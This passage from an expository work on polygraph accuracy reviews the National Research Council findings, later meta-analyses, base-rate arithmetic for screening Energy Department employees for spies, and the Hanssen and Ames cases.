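The committee had excluded studies that lacked independent evidence of the truth, but it thought some of this bias remained. The studies seldom recorded whether a suspect had confessed during the polygraph examination or because of it, or whether a failed test had led detectives to the evidence that settled the case. Examiners also usually know something about the case before they begin. If they expect guilt, they may run the interview in a way that makes the suspect more nervous, and scoring the charts blind afterwards does not remove that effect.

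Laboratory researchers avoid these problems because they decide who is guilty. But their conditions are unrealistically tidy. The test comes soon after the mock crime, the volunteers know exactly what they did, and the equipment and examiners are usually better than those in the field. Medical researchers have often compared a test's early results with its later record, and tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations, partly because ordinary patients have milder or more complicated conditions. The committee therefore expected polygraph tests to be less accurate in the field than in the laboratory.

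It is less clear whether higher stakes make the test more or less accurate. Polygraph examiners often argue that laboratory studies understate accuracy because volunteers have little to fear from being caught, while real liars are frightened and react more. But an innocent employee whose career depends on the test may also be frightened, which would produce more false positives. The National Research Council committee found only one laboratory study of known events with stakes that mattered to the subjects' lives outside the experiment, and it was too small to be useful. One earlier analysis that linked motivation to accuracy had counted bonuses of $5 to $20 as strong incentives.

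Another worry was that agencies that use the polygraph paid for much of the research. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute both trained examiners and sponsored studies of whether their methods worked. The National Research Council committee heard reports, mostly dating from the early 1990s, that agencies had suppressed unwelcome findings and removed researchers, but it did not investigate these reports. Two agencies did not supply unclassified studies that the committee had requested. Studies that polygraph agencies conducted or funded did not show higher accuracy than the others, but this is only modest reassurance because the categories overlapped. For example, one study that counted as independent academic work came from the university laboratory of a former employee of the institute.

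The volunteers also had no training in beating the test, and deliberate evasion may lower its accuracy further.

The committee could not say how far the range of 0.81 to 0.91 overstates real accuracy, but it said that neither theory nor data justified relying on the polygraph to perform at an A of 0.90 or above in practice. Many members would have put the upper limit considerably lower.

### Whether the test works equally well on everyone

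A test's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for some groups, and researchers had barely studied this possibility. Some people show frequent changes in skin conductance without any stimulus. In two experiments on concealed information, Waid and Orne (1980) found that examiners more often caught these people when they were guilty and more often flagged them when they were innocent. A later study for the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, using comparison questions, found no such relationship. Studies of personality also conflicted. Two research teams tested prison inmates with and without psychopathy and found no difference in how easily examiners caught their lies.

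The evidence on race is thin, and some of it is troubling. The National Research Council committee found only two studies that compared accuracy by race, and neither reported a significant difference. One used only 40 sets of charts, and the other, Reed (1993), covered 375 tests by trainee examiners at the institute. But Reed also mentioned an earlier, unpublished set of 1,141 training examinations, in which the 81 innocent African Americans failed significantly more often than the 320 innocent white people. The committee found one study of ethnicity, on Bedouin groups in Israel, but could not interpret it because the report was so poor. Most studies comparing men and women found no reliable difference in accuracy.

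The committee had reason to expect differences between groups, because research in social psychology suggests that people in stigmatized groups may react more strongly in a tense interview. The studies were too small to rule this out. If truthful members of one group fail more often, they will also undergo more interrogations and investigations, and an employer can't estimate how many more from the published data. Nobody knows whether scientists and other national security employees react the same way as the students and trainees in the experiments, either.

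### The studies of screening

All the reasons for caution apply more strongly to screening, which is what the Energy Department wanted the test for. Screening questions are vaguer, and spies are very rare among employees, whereas about half the people in a typical specific-incident study are guilty. The National Research Council committee therefore looked separately at seven studies of screening, including three that fell short of its minimum standards.

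Barland, Honts and Barger (1989) ran three experiments with general questions and volunteers who had committed mock offences. In the first, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty volunteers. The examiners' questions and methods varied, as did the standards of the supervisors who reviewed the results. The second experiment compared one examination on several issues with a series of examinations on single issues. Examiners caught more of the guilty but had little success identifying which offence each had committed. The third retested some of the people from the first, so earlier experience of the test may have affected the results. No designer of a screening programme would accept missing two in three liars, as examiners did in the first experiment, though that rate may reflect the lack of a standard procedure as much as the polygraph itself.

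The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute produced three studies of the TES, all of which showed better-than-chance accuracy. The only one to meet the committee's standards, an undated report by Reed, gave an A of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85 percent and a specificity of about 78 percent. At those rates, the test would miss about 15 of every 100 liars and flag about 22 of every 100 truthful people.

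The design of all three studies made the test look more accurate than it was. The researchers had told guilty volunteers to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so when an innocent volunteer was flagged and didn't confess, the examiner knew at once that the result was wrong. Examiners then asked the volunteer what else might explain the reaction, and the researchers removed some of those who gave an explanation. They did not look for other explanations when guilty volunteers failed, though some of them may also have reacted for reasons unrelated to their lie.

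Suppose 100 truthful volunteers take the test and 30 fail. If the researchers remove ten of those 30, they will report 20 failures among 90 people, a false positive rate of 22 percent instead of 30. An agency could defend this practice if it cleared real employees in the same way. But it would then be measuring the test and the follow-up interview together, and would also have to count how many guilty people could use the interview to clear themselves. The studies did not measure that, because the guilty volunteers had instructions to confess.

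The committee also saw unfinished reports on two more screening studies from the institute, done in 1997 and 2001. These studies shared many features with the earlier work and did little to change the committee's view.

Two small pilot studies, by Raskin and Kircher (1990) and Honts and Amato (1999), simulated the screening of job applicants. They divided volunteers into more groups than just liars and truth-tellers, and had other methodological problems. The polygraph accuracy they found was in the bottom quarter of the results the committee collected.

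Only one study used a real screening programme. Brownlie, Johnson and Knill (1998) examined 769 polygraph tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's international airport between 1995 and 1997. Examiners asked about convictions for traffic offences and felonies, bankruptcies, and marijuana use in the previous 30 days. The researchers checked the answers against public records and urine tests, and in an unreported number of cases they relied on confessions. The results correspond to an A of 0.81. The examiners had judged the charts by general impression, so the study did not meet the committee's standard for scoring.

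The airport applicants were probably easier to test than weapons scientists would be. Their questions were much clearer than one about unauthorized disclosure, because an applicant knows whether a court in Georgia has convicted him of a felony. More than three-quarters of them had also lied about at least one question, so the examiners were not searching for a rare offender. The committee guessed that security screening elsewhere would be less accurate.

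The simulated studies have a similar limitation. Everyone involved knows that a staged offence took place, and a volunteer who stole a document for the experiment knows exactly which question is about the theft. Real employees seldom have that certainty, so the committee expected polygraphs to be less accurate in real screening. It found no strong evidence in any of these studies that polygraph screening is valid.

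No research supports using the polygraph to predict conduct. The theory behind the test concerns lies about the past, and the committee found no study with even indirect evidence that testing people before hiring them could predict later misconduct.

### The profession's case and the critics' answer

Supporters of the polygraph often say that critics hold it to a standard that few other tests could meet. In 2003 the American Polygraph Association, the profession's main body in the United States, published a comparison by Philip Crewson that made this case with data. Crewson had written it in 2001 for the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. He gathered results from 198 studies of polygraph tests, medical imaging such as X-rays and ultrasound, and psychological assessments such as personality inventories. These were his averages for tests on real cases:

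| Type of test | Polygraph | Medical imaging | Psychological assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 59% | 79% | 74% |
| Screening: specificity | 90% | 94% | 78% |
| Investigating a suspected problem: sensitivity | 92% | 83% | 72% |
| Investigating a suspected problem: specificity | 83% | 88% | 67% |

The polygraph compares well with tests in the other two fields when it is used to investigate known events, but in screening it had the lowest sensitivity of the three. Crewson had found only two field studies of polygraph screening, with sensitivities of 45 and 73 percent. He warned that he had not tried to judge the quality of the research, that his averages were not estimates for any particular test, and that the three fields were not directly comparable. The confession problem would also inflate the 92 percent figure.

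The National Research Council committee partly accepted the comparison with medical tests, agreeing that published polygraph accuracy resembles that of various diagnostic tests. But a woman with a suspicious mammogram can have a further test that usually shows whether she has cancer. The value of an imperfect screening test depends on whether such a follow-up test exists and on how common the condition is among the people screened.

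The American Polygraph Association also tried to raise standards, deciding in 2007 that from 2012 its members must use techniques with published evidence of accuracy. It required a mean accuracy of at least 0.90 for examinations meant as evidence and 0.80 for those meant only to help an investigation. A committee made up largely of the association's officers, Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, then reviewed the research. In *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (2011), they pooled 38 studies covering 3,723 examinations and found fourteen combinations of question format and scoring method that met the requirements. Near the end of the committee's work, the association's board set a much lower requirement for screening techniques, which needed only to be significantly more accurate than chance.

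Gougler and colleagues conceded several of the critics' points, including that field studies may overestimate accuracy because confirmed cases are more likely to have correct results. One study in their sample relied entirely on confessions and reported near-perfect accuracy. The committee treated two techniques as outliers because they scored far above the rest, and their developers had written studies supporting them. The committee also offered to help the developers of techniques that lacked enough published research, and new studies of several formats, including a screening test with directed lies, were ready in time for the survey. This made the survey more complete, but many of the people who produced and judged the evidence had a professional stake in the outcome. Advocates of the polygraph now commonly put its mean accuracy at 0.89 for known events and 0.85 for screening on several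 issues, with a 95 percent range for screening from 0.77 to 0.93.

In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), the critics Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed research from the fifteen years after the National Research Council's report. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the report's main findings still stood, including that the error rate of comparison question tests is unknown. They also accused supporters of misrepresenting the report as evidence that the tests are at least 90 percent accurate. They are right about this, because the committee had warned against relying on a value of 0.90 for the accuracy index A and had said that A is not a percentage.

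Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) replied in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* with 138 datasets, the largest collection so far. Honts, a psychologist, had worked on several of the earlier screening studies. Handler had served on the American Polygraph Association's 2011 committee and worked for Converus, which sells lie detection technology. They included weak studies to test whether design affected the results. They measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's guilt or innocence and the examiner's verdict, counting inconclusive verdicts as halfway between guilty and innocent. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means no errors.

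The average correlation was 0.69. If half the people were lying, errors were equally common among liars and truthful people, and no result was inconclusive, examiners would be right about 85 percent of the time. An A of 0.86 gave about 78 percent on similar assumptions, so the later estimate is only somewhat higher. Honts and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the subjects' motivation, detected no publication bias, and concluded that laboratory results apply to the field. They dismissed most of Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's objections as unsupported speculation, but accepted that the field research has limitations and that problems within the profession lower accuracy in practice.

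The finding on motivation is evidence that fear does not overwhelm the test, at least at the levels of motivation researchers have studied. The agreement between laboratory and field studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because if confessions inflate the field results, real accuracy could be lower than either estimate. More datasets of the same kind would make the average more precise without removing this bias.

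Since 2019, the debate has also been mainly about forensic use, in criminal investigations and the courts. Honts and colleagues described most of the published research as forensic, and noted that probably only a very small share of the people screened for national security are guilty. The articles in a 2022 issue of the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* covered topics such as automated presentation of the questions, the type of comparison question and scoring software. This work may improve the procedure, but an agency cannot use experiments on volunteers or the files of criminal suspects to work out how many spies its screening programme would catch.

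The National Research Council committee described studies that would better measure the polygraph's accuracy. An agency could send actors with false stories to be tested among its real job applicants, without telling the examiners. It could give some examiners the charts of a person in the next room instead of the person they were interviewing, to find out how much of their success comes from the recording and how much from the interview. It could also mix old charts of spies caught by other means with charts of randomly chosen colleagues, and ask examiners to score them without knowing which were which. The committee acknowledged that such studies would be expensive and awkward to run, and that agencies confident in the polygraph might think it unethical to withhold real results from examiners. It had found no field experiments in the literature on polygraph accuracy.

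## How many innocent people fail and how many spies pass

Even a very accurate polygraph test would fail many more innocent employees than spies, because almost nobody at a weapons laboratory is a spy. Statisticians call the share of tested people who are guilty the base rate. It may be one in two in a criminal investigation, but for espionage among people with security clearances it is probably one in a thousand or less.

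### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council committee calculated results for a hypothetical group of 10,000 laboratory employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index (A) of 0.90, which it thought no polygraph programme was likely to reach, so real results should be worse. The number of innocent people who fail and the number of spies who pass depend on the threshold for failing.

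| Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who fail per spy caught | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 340 | 68 | 1.4% |
| 2 of 10 | 39 | 20 | 4.9% |

If the agency sets the threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,606 people fail, and the polygraph cannot show which eight are spies. Moving the threshold so that only 39 loyal employees fail lets eight spies pass and keep their access. The second threshold looks far better when judged by overall accuracy, which is about 99.5 percent, compared with 84 percent for the first.

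The third column is the false positive index, the number of truthful people flagged for each guilty person correctly flagged. The last column is the positive predictive value, the chance that a person who fails is guilty. It equals 1 / (index + 1), so an index of 200 means a chance of 1 in 201.

### Where the numbers come from

The predictive value follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Spies who fail make up s × b of everyone tested, and loyal employees who fail make up f × (1 − b). So:

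chance that a person who fails is a spy = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

With b at 0.001, s at 0.80 and f at 0.16, this is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.15984), or 0.5 percent.

The false positive rate depends on A and on the sensitivity the agency wants. To connect them, the National Research Council committee assumed that the scores of truthful people form a bell curve, and that the scores of liars form another bell curve of the same width, centred higher up the scale. Call the distance between the two centres d, measured in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The calculation then takes three steps:

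1. A is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person. The difference between their scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so A = Φ(d/√2), and therefore d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A).
2. To catch a share s of the liars, the agency must put the threshold at d − Φ⁻¹(s), measured from the centre of the truthful people's curve.
3. The share of truthful people above that threshold is f = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d).

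For an A of 0.90, d is 1.81. A sensitivity of 80 percent puts the threshold at 1.81 − 0.84 = 0.97, and 16.6 percent of truthful people score above it. The table's figure of 1,598 corresponds to 16.0 percent. The committee's own numbers vary by about this much, and an endnote in the National Research Council's report gives 1,664 for the same case. The committee chose the model for its simplicity and warned readers not to take the results literally, though it expected any realistic curve to give numbers of the same order of magnitude. An employer can rely on the estimate that more than a thousand truthful people would fail, but not on the exact figure.

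In the one acceptable study of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage (TES), A was 0.90, and 85 percent of liars and about 22 percent of truthful people failed. For that accuracy and sensitivity, the formula also predicts that 22 percent of truthful people fail. At that rate, about 2,200 loyal people among the 10,000 employees would fail.

An A of 0.90 is generous. The median for laboratory studies of known events was 0.86, and a quarter of those studies fell below about 0.81. To catch eight of the ten spies, the agency would fail about 25 percent of truthful people (roughly 2,460 loyal employees) if A is 0.86, and about 34 percent (roughly 3,440) if it is 0.81. A threshold that catches only two spies would flag about 90 loyal employees if A is 0.86 and 190 if it is 0.81, compared with 39 if it is 0.90. The committee expected screening to be less accurate than tests about known events, so the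 number of loyal employees who fail may be even higher.

### Why the base rate matters more than accuracy

The false positive index is the product of two numbers:

false positive index = (f / s) × (1 − b) / b

Only the first depends on the test. The second depends on who takes it. When half the people are guilty, the second number is 1, and when one in a thousand is guilty, it is 999. An agency can train its examiners better or buy better sensors without changing it at all. The National Research Council committee calculated the index for a range of cases. These are its values when the threshold catches 80 percent of the guilty:

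| Base rate | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 | A = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 | 741 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 | 73 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

A test with an A of 0.60 is only a little better than guessing, but its index is less than four times that of a test with an A of 0.90. The index changes a thousandfold between the top and bottom rows.

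This is why a detective and a security officer can use the same polygraph and reach opposite opinions of it. Suppose police give the test from the first table, with the same error rates as in the laboratory example, to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. If the threshold catches 80 percent of the guilty, 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent suspects fail, so 83 percent of those who fail are guilty. If it catches 20 percent, 1,000 guilty and 19 innocent suspects fail, so 98 percent of those who fail are guilty. The National Research Council committee warned people who think the polygraph works well enough in criminal cases not to assume that this justifies screening.

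By the same model, a test would need an A of about 0.998 to catch eight of the ten spies while failing only eight loyal employees. One of the seven field studies reported an accuracy that high, but its author was evaluating his own method, and the committee thought all the field studies overstated real accuracy.

Nobody knows the base rate of spies, but the committee put rough bounds on it. It counted one major spy caught in the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. Even with ten times as many spies, the base rate would be 1 in 10,000. At an A of 0.90, detecting 80 percent of them would mean flagging about 2,000 loyal agents for each spy caught. The example with ten spies therefore probably overstates the polygraph's performance, because it assumes too high a base rate as well as too high an accuracy.

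The base rate also depends on what the agency is looking for. If half the staff had committed some small breach and lied about it, most of those who failed would be guilty of it, but their failures would still be very weak evidence of espionage.

Screening flags fewer innocent people for each guilty one when a larger share of those tested are guilty. The committee gave the example of several hundred people detained in Afghanistan in late 2001, of whom a sizable proportion may have belonged to Al Qaeda. If one in ten did, a test with an A of 0.80 that caught 80 percent of them would flag about four innocent detainees for each member. Interrogators might also be able to ask about the layout of training camps, which few outsiders would know. The committee did not claim that the polygraph would work well there, particularly given problems of translation and culture. An employer could also raise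 the base rate by testing only people already suspected on other evidence, but that would be investigating suspects, not screening the workforce.

### What a pass is worth

Passing the test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, but that chance was already very low. Before the test, each of the 10,000 employees has a 0.10 percent chance of being a spy. With the threshold that catches eight of the ten spies, 8,394 people pass, including two spies, so the chance for someone who passes falls to 0.02 percent. With the threshold that catches two spies, 9,959 people pass, including eight spies, and the chance falls only to 0.08 percent.

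An employee who gets the first pass is about four times less likely to be a spy than the average employee, so that pass carries some information. The second carries hardly any, because 99.92 percent of the people who got it were loyal, compared with 99.90 percent of all employees.

In the criminal example, at the threshold that catches 20 percent of the guilty, 8,981 suspects pass, and 4,000 of them are guilty. Passing lowers the probability that a suspect is guilty only from 50 percent to 45 percent.

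### Suspicious and friendly thresholds

The National Research Council committee called a threshold "suspicious" if it flags many people in order to catch most of the guilty, and "friendly" if it flags few people and lets most or many of the guilty pass. For a test with an A of 0.80, one suspicious threshold would flag 88 percent of liars and 50 percent of truthful people, and a friendly one would flag 50 percent of liars and 12 percent of truthful people. A balanced threshold between them correctly classifies 72.5 percent of each group.

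Decision theorists recommend the threshold that minimises the total harm from both kinds of error, but no scientific finding determines what that threshold is. It depends on how common spies are and how bad each error is. When spies are rare, nearly all the errors are loyal people failing, which favours a lenient threshold, but the enormous damage one missed spy could do favours a strict one. False positives also do less harm among applicants than among experienced staff. They do less harm to a baggage screener than to a nuclear physicist, because the physicist is harder to replace and may struggle to find comparable work. The Energy Department's employees were hard to replace, its secrets were among the most dangerous in the world, and the test questions were vague. The National Research Council committee considered the department's situation unfavourable to the polygraph on every count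 it examined.

When the threshold is made more suspicious, more loyal people fail for each extra spy caught than the average number of false positives per spy suggests. In the example of 10,000 employees, catching five spies instead of two means 301 more loyal people fail, about 100 for each extra spy. Catching eight instead of five means another 1,258 fail, about 420 for each extra spy. Someone could reasonably accept that to stop the theft of a warhead design. The committee declined to settle the matter with a formal cost-benefit calculation because it saw no scientific basis for putting staff morale and a slightly better chance of catching a spy on the same numerical scale.

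Agencies seldom chose their threshold openly. The National Research Council committee found that officials showed little awareness that setting a threshold is a policy decision, and perhaps some resistance to the idea because it makes the polygraph sound less scientific. Officials may also lack full control over the threshold. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 charts on an eight-point scale of confidence in the person's guilt. With the same cutoff on that scale, the share of innocent people flagged would have ranged from 27 to 76 percent, depending on the interpreter. An examiner can also change the effective threshold without changing the scoring rules, by making the interview more or less intimidating.

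The agencies' results suggest they used friendly thresholds. The Department of Defense reported 8,784 counterintelligence-scope examinations, in which 290 people, about 3 percent, showed significant responses, gave substantive information, or both. According to the National Research Council, a test that about 3 percent of loyal people fail would catch 48 percent of spies at an A of 0.90, 25 percent at 0.80 and 14 percent at 0.70, so most spies would pass.

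The 290 also include people who talked without necessarily failing, so the charts alone may have flagged even fewer. The Energy Department's first 2,000 tests produced 85 significant responses, or about 4 percent. In the TES study, 22 percent of truthful volunteers failed. An agency that fails only 3 or 4 percent of its staff therefore cannot claim the study's 85 percent sensitivity, because that figure comes from a threshold at which many more people fail.

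The committee accepted that a friendly threshold might be defensible if the aim is to deter spies or draw out admissions. But such a programme will miss most of the spies who are neither deterred nor willing to confess.

### Testing the same person again

Employees in the Energy Department's programme had to be retested at least every five years, so a long-serving spy would face several tests. The committee considered how repeated testing might have worked on Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent arrested in 2001 for spying for Moscow.

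After Hanssen's arrest the FBI tested about 700 of its staff. In April 2002 its director said that fewer than 1 percent of them had results that remained unresolved and under investigation. If 1 percent of loyal people fail, the test will catch 30 percent of spies at an A of 0.90, 13 percent at 0.80 and 7 percent at 0.70. Suppose that Hanssen had taken such a test three times during 15 years of spying, and that each test was a fresh chance of catching him. His chance of failing at least once would then be:

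- 66 percent at an A of 0.90 (1 − 0.70³);
- 34 percent at an A of 0.80 (1 − 0.87³);
- 20 percent at an A of 0.70 (1 − 0.93³).

Even in the best case, the spy would have had a 49 percent chance of passing the first two tests. The National Research Council committee concluded that he would probably have done considerable damage before any test caught him, and that he would most likely never have failed unless the test was so accurate that the committee considered the assumption unduly optimistic. The committee also assumed that he would not try to beat the test. If he had failed, he would have been one of many people who did, nearly all of them innocent.

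The FBI's figure leaves out people who reacted at first and then satisfied the examiner, so more than 1 percent may have failed initially. Hanssen might have been among them, but he would then have had a chance to explain away his reaction to the examiner.

The calculation also assumes that errors in the three tests are independent, which there are good reasons to doubt. A spy who does not think of what he did as "espionage" will still be untroubled by the word five years later. Someone who has learned to control the reactions that the sensors record can do it again. A loyal scientist who reacts because of an old, minor lapse may remember it at every test. Taking the test once may also change how a person reacts the next time, and an examiner who knows an earlier result may be influenced by it. The National Research Council committee found little research on whether people get the same result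 when they take a comparison question test twice.

If a spy who passed one test would pass them all, three tests would catch no more spies than one, and at an A of 0.90 Hanssen's chance of failing at least one would stay at 30 percent. The true figure is probably between 30 and 66 percent, but no study shows where in that range it falls.

Repeated testing can also cause more loyal employees to fail. At the suspicious threshold, 16 percent of them fail a single test. If they took three tests and the results were independent, 41 percent would fail at least once, or about 4,070 of the 9,990. If each person's result never changed, the same 1,598 people would fail all three.

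The same uncertainty affects an agency that retests only those who fail. If the errors were independent, about six spies and 256 loyal employees among the 1,606 people who failed would fail again, and the false positive index would fall from 200 to 40. If people failed again for the same reasons, the second test would clear nobody. An agency cannot assume the better result without measuring how often truthful people fail twice.

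### The committee's conclusion

The National Research Council committee concluded that polygraph screening left the Energy Department with "an unacceptable choice" between wrongly judging too many loyal employees deceptive and missing too many serious threats. It called the test's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening in federal agencies".

The conclusion holds even if polygraphs are more accurate than the committee believed. Advocates commonly put the accuracy of screening tests at about 85 percent. If the test were right about 85 percent of spies and 85 percent of loyal employees, it would catch eight or nine of the ten spies and fail about 1,500 loyal people, or roughly 176 for each spy caught. At 93 percent, the top of the advocates' range, it would still fail about 700 loyal people, or 75 for each spy caught.

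## Acting on a failed or a passed test

The Energy Department's rule on polygraph screening barred the department and its contractors from taking an "adverse personnel action", such as dismissal, solely because of a polygraph result. They also could not substitute the result for any other investigation that the rules required.

The National Research Council committee tried to find out how officials weighed a failed test against what else they knew about an employee. It asked repeatedly for the department's manual on the subject. Officials first said the manual was for official use only, and later that they were still writing it. The committee found no written standards at the department or, as far as it could tell, at any other agency. Officials apparently used their own judgment to weigh the evidence, subject to review by supervisors and to the employee's right to contest the decision.

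### The choices after a failed test

An agency can respond to a failed test in several ways, and it can combine them:

| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | It is cheap and quick, and may remove a reaction caused by noise or a misunderstood question | The same person may react again for the same innocent reason |
| Interview | It may clear up a misunderstanding or draw an admission | A spy can offer a harmless explanation |
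| Investigation | Bank, travel and computer records do not depend on a person's nerves | It is slow and expensive, and seldom proves innocence |
| Suspension of access | It limits the damage a spy can do in the meantime | It stops a loyal person's work and warns a guilty one |
| Dismissal, or permanent loss of access | It removes the risk if the result is right | If one employee in a thousand is a spy, the result is nearly always wrong |

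The National Research Council committee advised agencies to use a failed test together with other information and "only as a trigger for further testing and investigation". McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, accepted this advice at a hearing in September 2003 (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *DOE Polygraph Program*, 2003). He compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which security officers investigate without assuming it is true, because the tipster may be malicious or mistaken.

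Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the National Research Council committee, doubted the comparison. He told the senators that an anonymous tip about an employee would not lead the department to open a full investigation. A tip also usually alleges something an investigator can check, such as a meeting or a missing document, whereas a significant response to a question about espionage gives the investigator nothing that specific.

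The number of investigations depends on the threshold. In the example of 10,000 employees, an agency must investigate 1,606 people to catch eight of the ten spies, or 41 to catch two.

At one point, the CIA had "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases", failed tests that it could neither confirm nor dismiss. A commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, described these cases in its 2002 review of the bureau's security. It wrote that the officers concerned were in "practical suspension", sometimes for years, and that the effect on morale was devastating. The commission recommended that the FBI take no adverse action solely because of a polygraph result. Such a rule might not have helped the CIA's officers much, because an agency can leave a case open without taking formal action.

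The commission also recommended testing only the staff who posed the greatest risk, and claimed that this would minimize the risk of false positives. The National Research Council committee pointed out that testing fewer people reduces the total number of false positives and the cost of investigating them, but that each truthful person who takes the test is just as likely to fail it.

McSlarrow described a similar problem at the Energy Department. Officials sometimes never decided whether to grant an employee access, because nobody wanted to approve it without evidence that the person was loyal. He proposed that a board review unresolved cases, in consultation with the director of the employee's laboratory. He also proposed extending the rule so that officials could no longer deny access because of a test result alone. The existing ban on adverse personnel actions partly missed the point,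 he said, because the department used the test to decide who could have access to secrets, not whom to employ. For some staff, though, losing access could mean losing the job.

McSlarrow also wanted investigators to go further than they would for an ordinary clearance. They might examine a person's finances and net worth, foreign travel and contacts, and medical and psychological records. If they found nothing, the employee would keep access. He was fairly confident that such an investigation would expose a real spy, though he called this a personal judgment.

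### Why weak screening tests work better in medicine

Doctors routinely use screening tests whose positive results are mostly wrong. Mammograms and blood tests for prostate-specific antigen, a protein associated with prostate cancer, both flag many healthy people. Doctors accept this because the tests are cheap and they can follow a positive result with a biopsy, which is more accurate but also more expensive and invasive. They can therefore set a low threshold for a positive screening result, so that they miss few cancers, and use biopsies to rule out cancer in healthy people.

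Statisticians call this serial testing. Suppose security officers had an equivalent of the biopsy, a second test that correctly classified 99 percent of spies and 99 percent of loyal people, and whose errors were unrelated to those of the polygraph. If they gave it to the 1,606 people who failed the polygraph at the suspicious threshold, about 16 of the 1,598 loyal employees would fail again, and almost certainly all eight spies would. About one in three of the people still under suspicion would then be a spy, compared with one in 201 after the polygraph alone.

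No test more accurate than the polygraph exists for the second stage. The National Research Council committee knew of none, and Fienberg told the senators that a second polygraph was not good enough. The agencies therefore used a detailed investigation for this. An investigation can confirm guilt, for example by finding unexplained cash, but it can rarely confirm innocence, because a careful spy's records may look the same as a loyal employee's. A biopsy, by contrast, takes tissue from the place where the doctor suspects a tumour.

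Investigations also cost far more than polygraph tests, which pushes agencies towards the friendly thresholds they seem to have used. But a first-stage screen is meant to let few guilty people through, and a friendly threshold defeats that purpose.

An agency could partly avoid this difficulty by giving an independent test before the polygraph. If that test cleared most of the loyal people, a larger share of those who took the polygraph would be spies, and fewer loyal people would fail for each spy caught. The committee found no research on this idea or on whether the polygraph belongs early or late in a series of checks. It also found no study that measured whether adding a polygraph to background checks, interviews and psychological tests made the final decision more accurate.

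### Why follow-up questions may pursue the wrong topic

An examiner who sees a reaction to a question about foreign contacts will naturally ask more about that subject. This may be a mistake, because many of the guilty volunteers in the Defense Department's first experiment did not react most strongly to the question about their own crime.

If the examiner questions a spy about the wrong topic, the spy can answer truthfully and look relieved, and may well pass another test on that topic alone. A loyal employee who has reacted to the same question may search his memory for something to confess, and a trivial lapse may satisfy everyone. A spy can also confess a trivial lapse, and the screening experiments did not measure how often that would work.

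Investigators can make the same mistake on a larger scale. In Wen Ho Lee's case, they spent years investigating the suspected loss of one warhead design and did not notice that he was copying weapons codes to tapes. McSlarrow's broader investigation would reduce this risk, since an unexplained bank deposit is suspicious no matter which secret the person sold. It would also expose many more loyal people to a search of their private affairs.

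### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, passed three polygraph tests. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he took his entry test on 23 March 1962 and admitted that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle. The examiner found him "not sparkling, but a friendly, direct type" and passed him. There is no reason to think this result was wrong, because Ames began spying 23 years later, in the spring of 1985. By then he was in charge of counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations. He later admitted betraying "virtually all Soviet agents of the CIA" known to him, and many of the agency's sources were executed.

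He passed again in 1986. A correct result that year would have stopped him from doing further damage, but by then he had been spying for many months, and the CIA was already losing its sources.

Ames took his third test in April 1991, and by then the CIA had grounds for suspicion. He earned less than $70,000 a year but had paid cash for a $540,000 house. A colleague reported his new wealth in late 1989, and an officer in the Counterintelligence Center, which was looking for a possible spy, began to check his finances. The officer found several large cash transactions, but nobody considered them particularly significant. Ames told people that his Colombian-born wife came from a wealthy family. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards* reported that this story apparently went unchecked for some time.

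According to the CIA Inspector General's 1994 report, the Counterintelligence Center passed its information about Ames to the Office of Security in 1990, and the office ran a background investigation and scheduled a polygraph. The investigation was thorough and raised more questions about Ames's spending, but nobody gave its findings to the polygraph examiners. The Office of Security concluded that Ames had shown no indications of deception on the test.

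Accounts differ on how clean Ames's charts were. A draft of the inspector general's report criticized the examiners for passing him both times despite indications that he had lied on key financial questions, according to the Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*. The published abstract of the report concluded that a wider decline in the agency's security work, including its polygraph programme, appeared to have helped Ames pass. Supporters of the polygraph can therefore argue that the examiners failed, not the test. This is a fair point about Ames, but an agency's polygraph results also depend on its examiners, their workload and what their colleagues tell them.

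After passing the test, Ames stayed in posts with access to highly sensitive information, although some colleagues suspected him. The CIA did not decide to finish the inquiry into his finances until March 1992, eleven months after the test. It is hard to say how much of this delay the pass caused. The inspector general mostly blamed managers who gave the search too little attention and too few people. He also listed the polygraph, along with financial analysis, among the techniques that the agency had failed to use fully.

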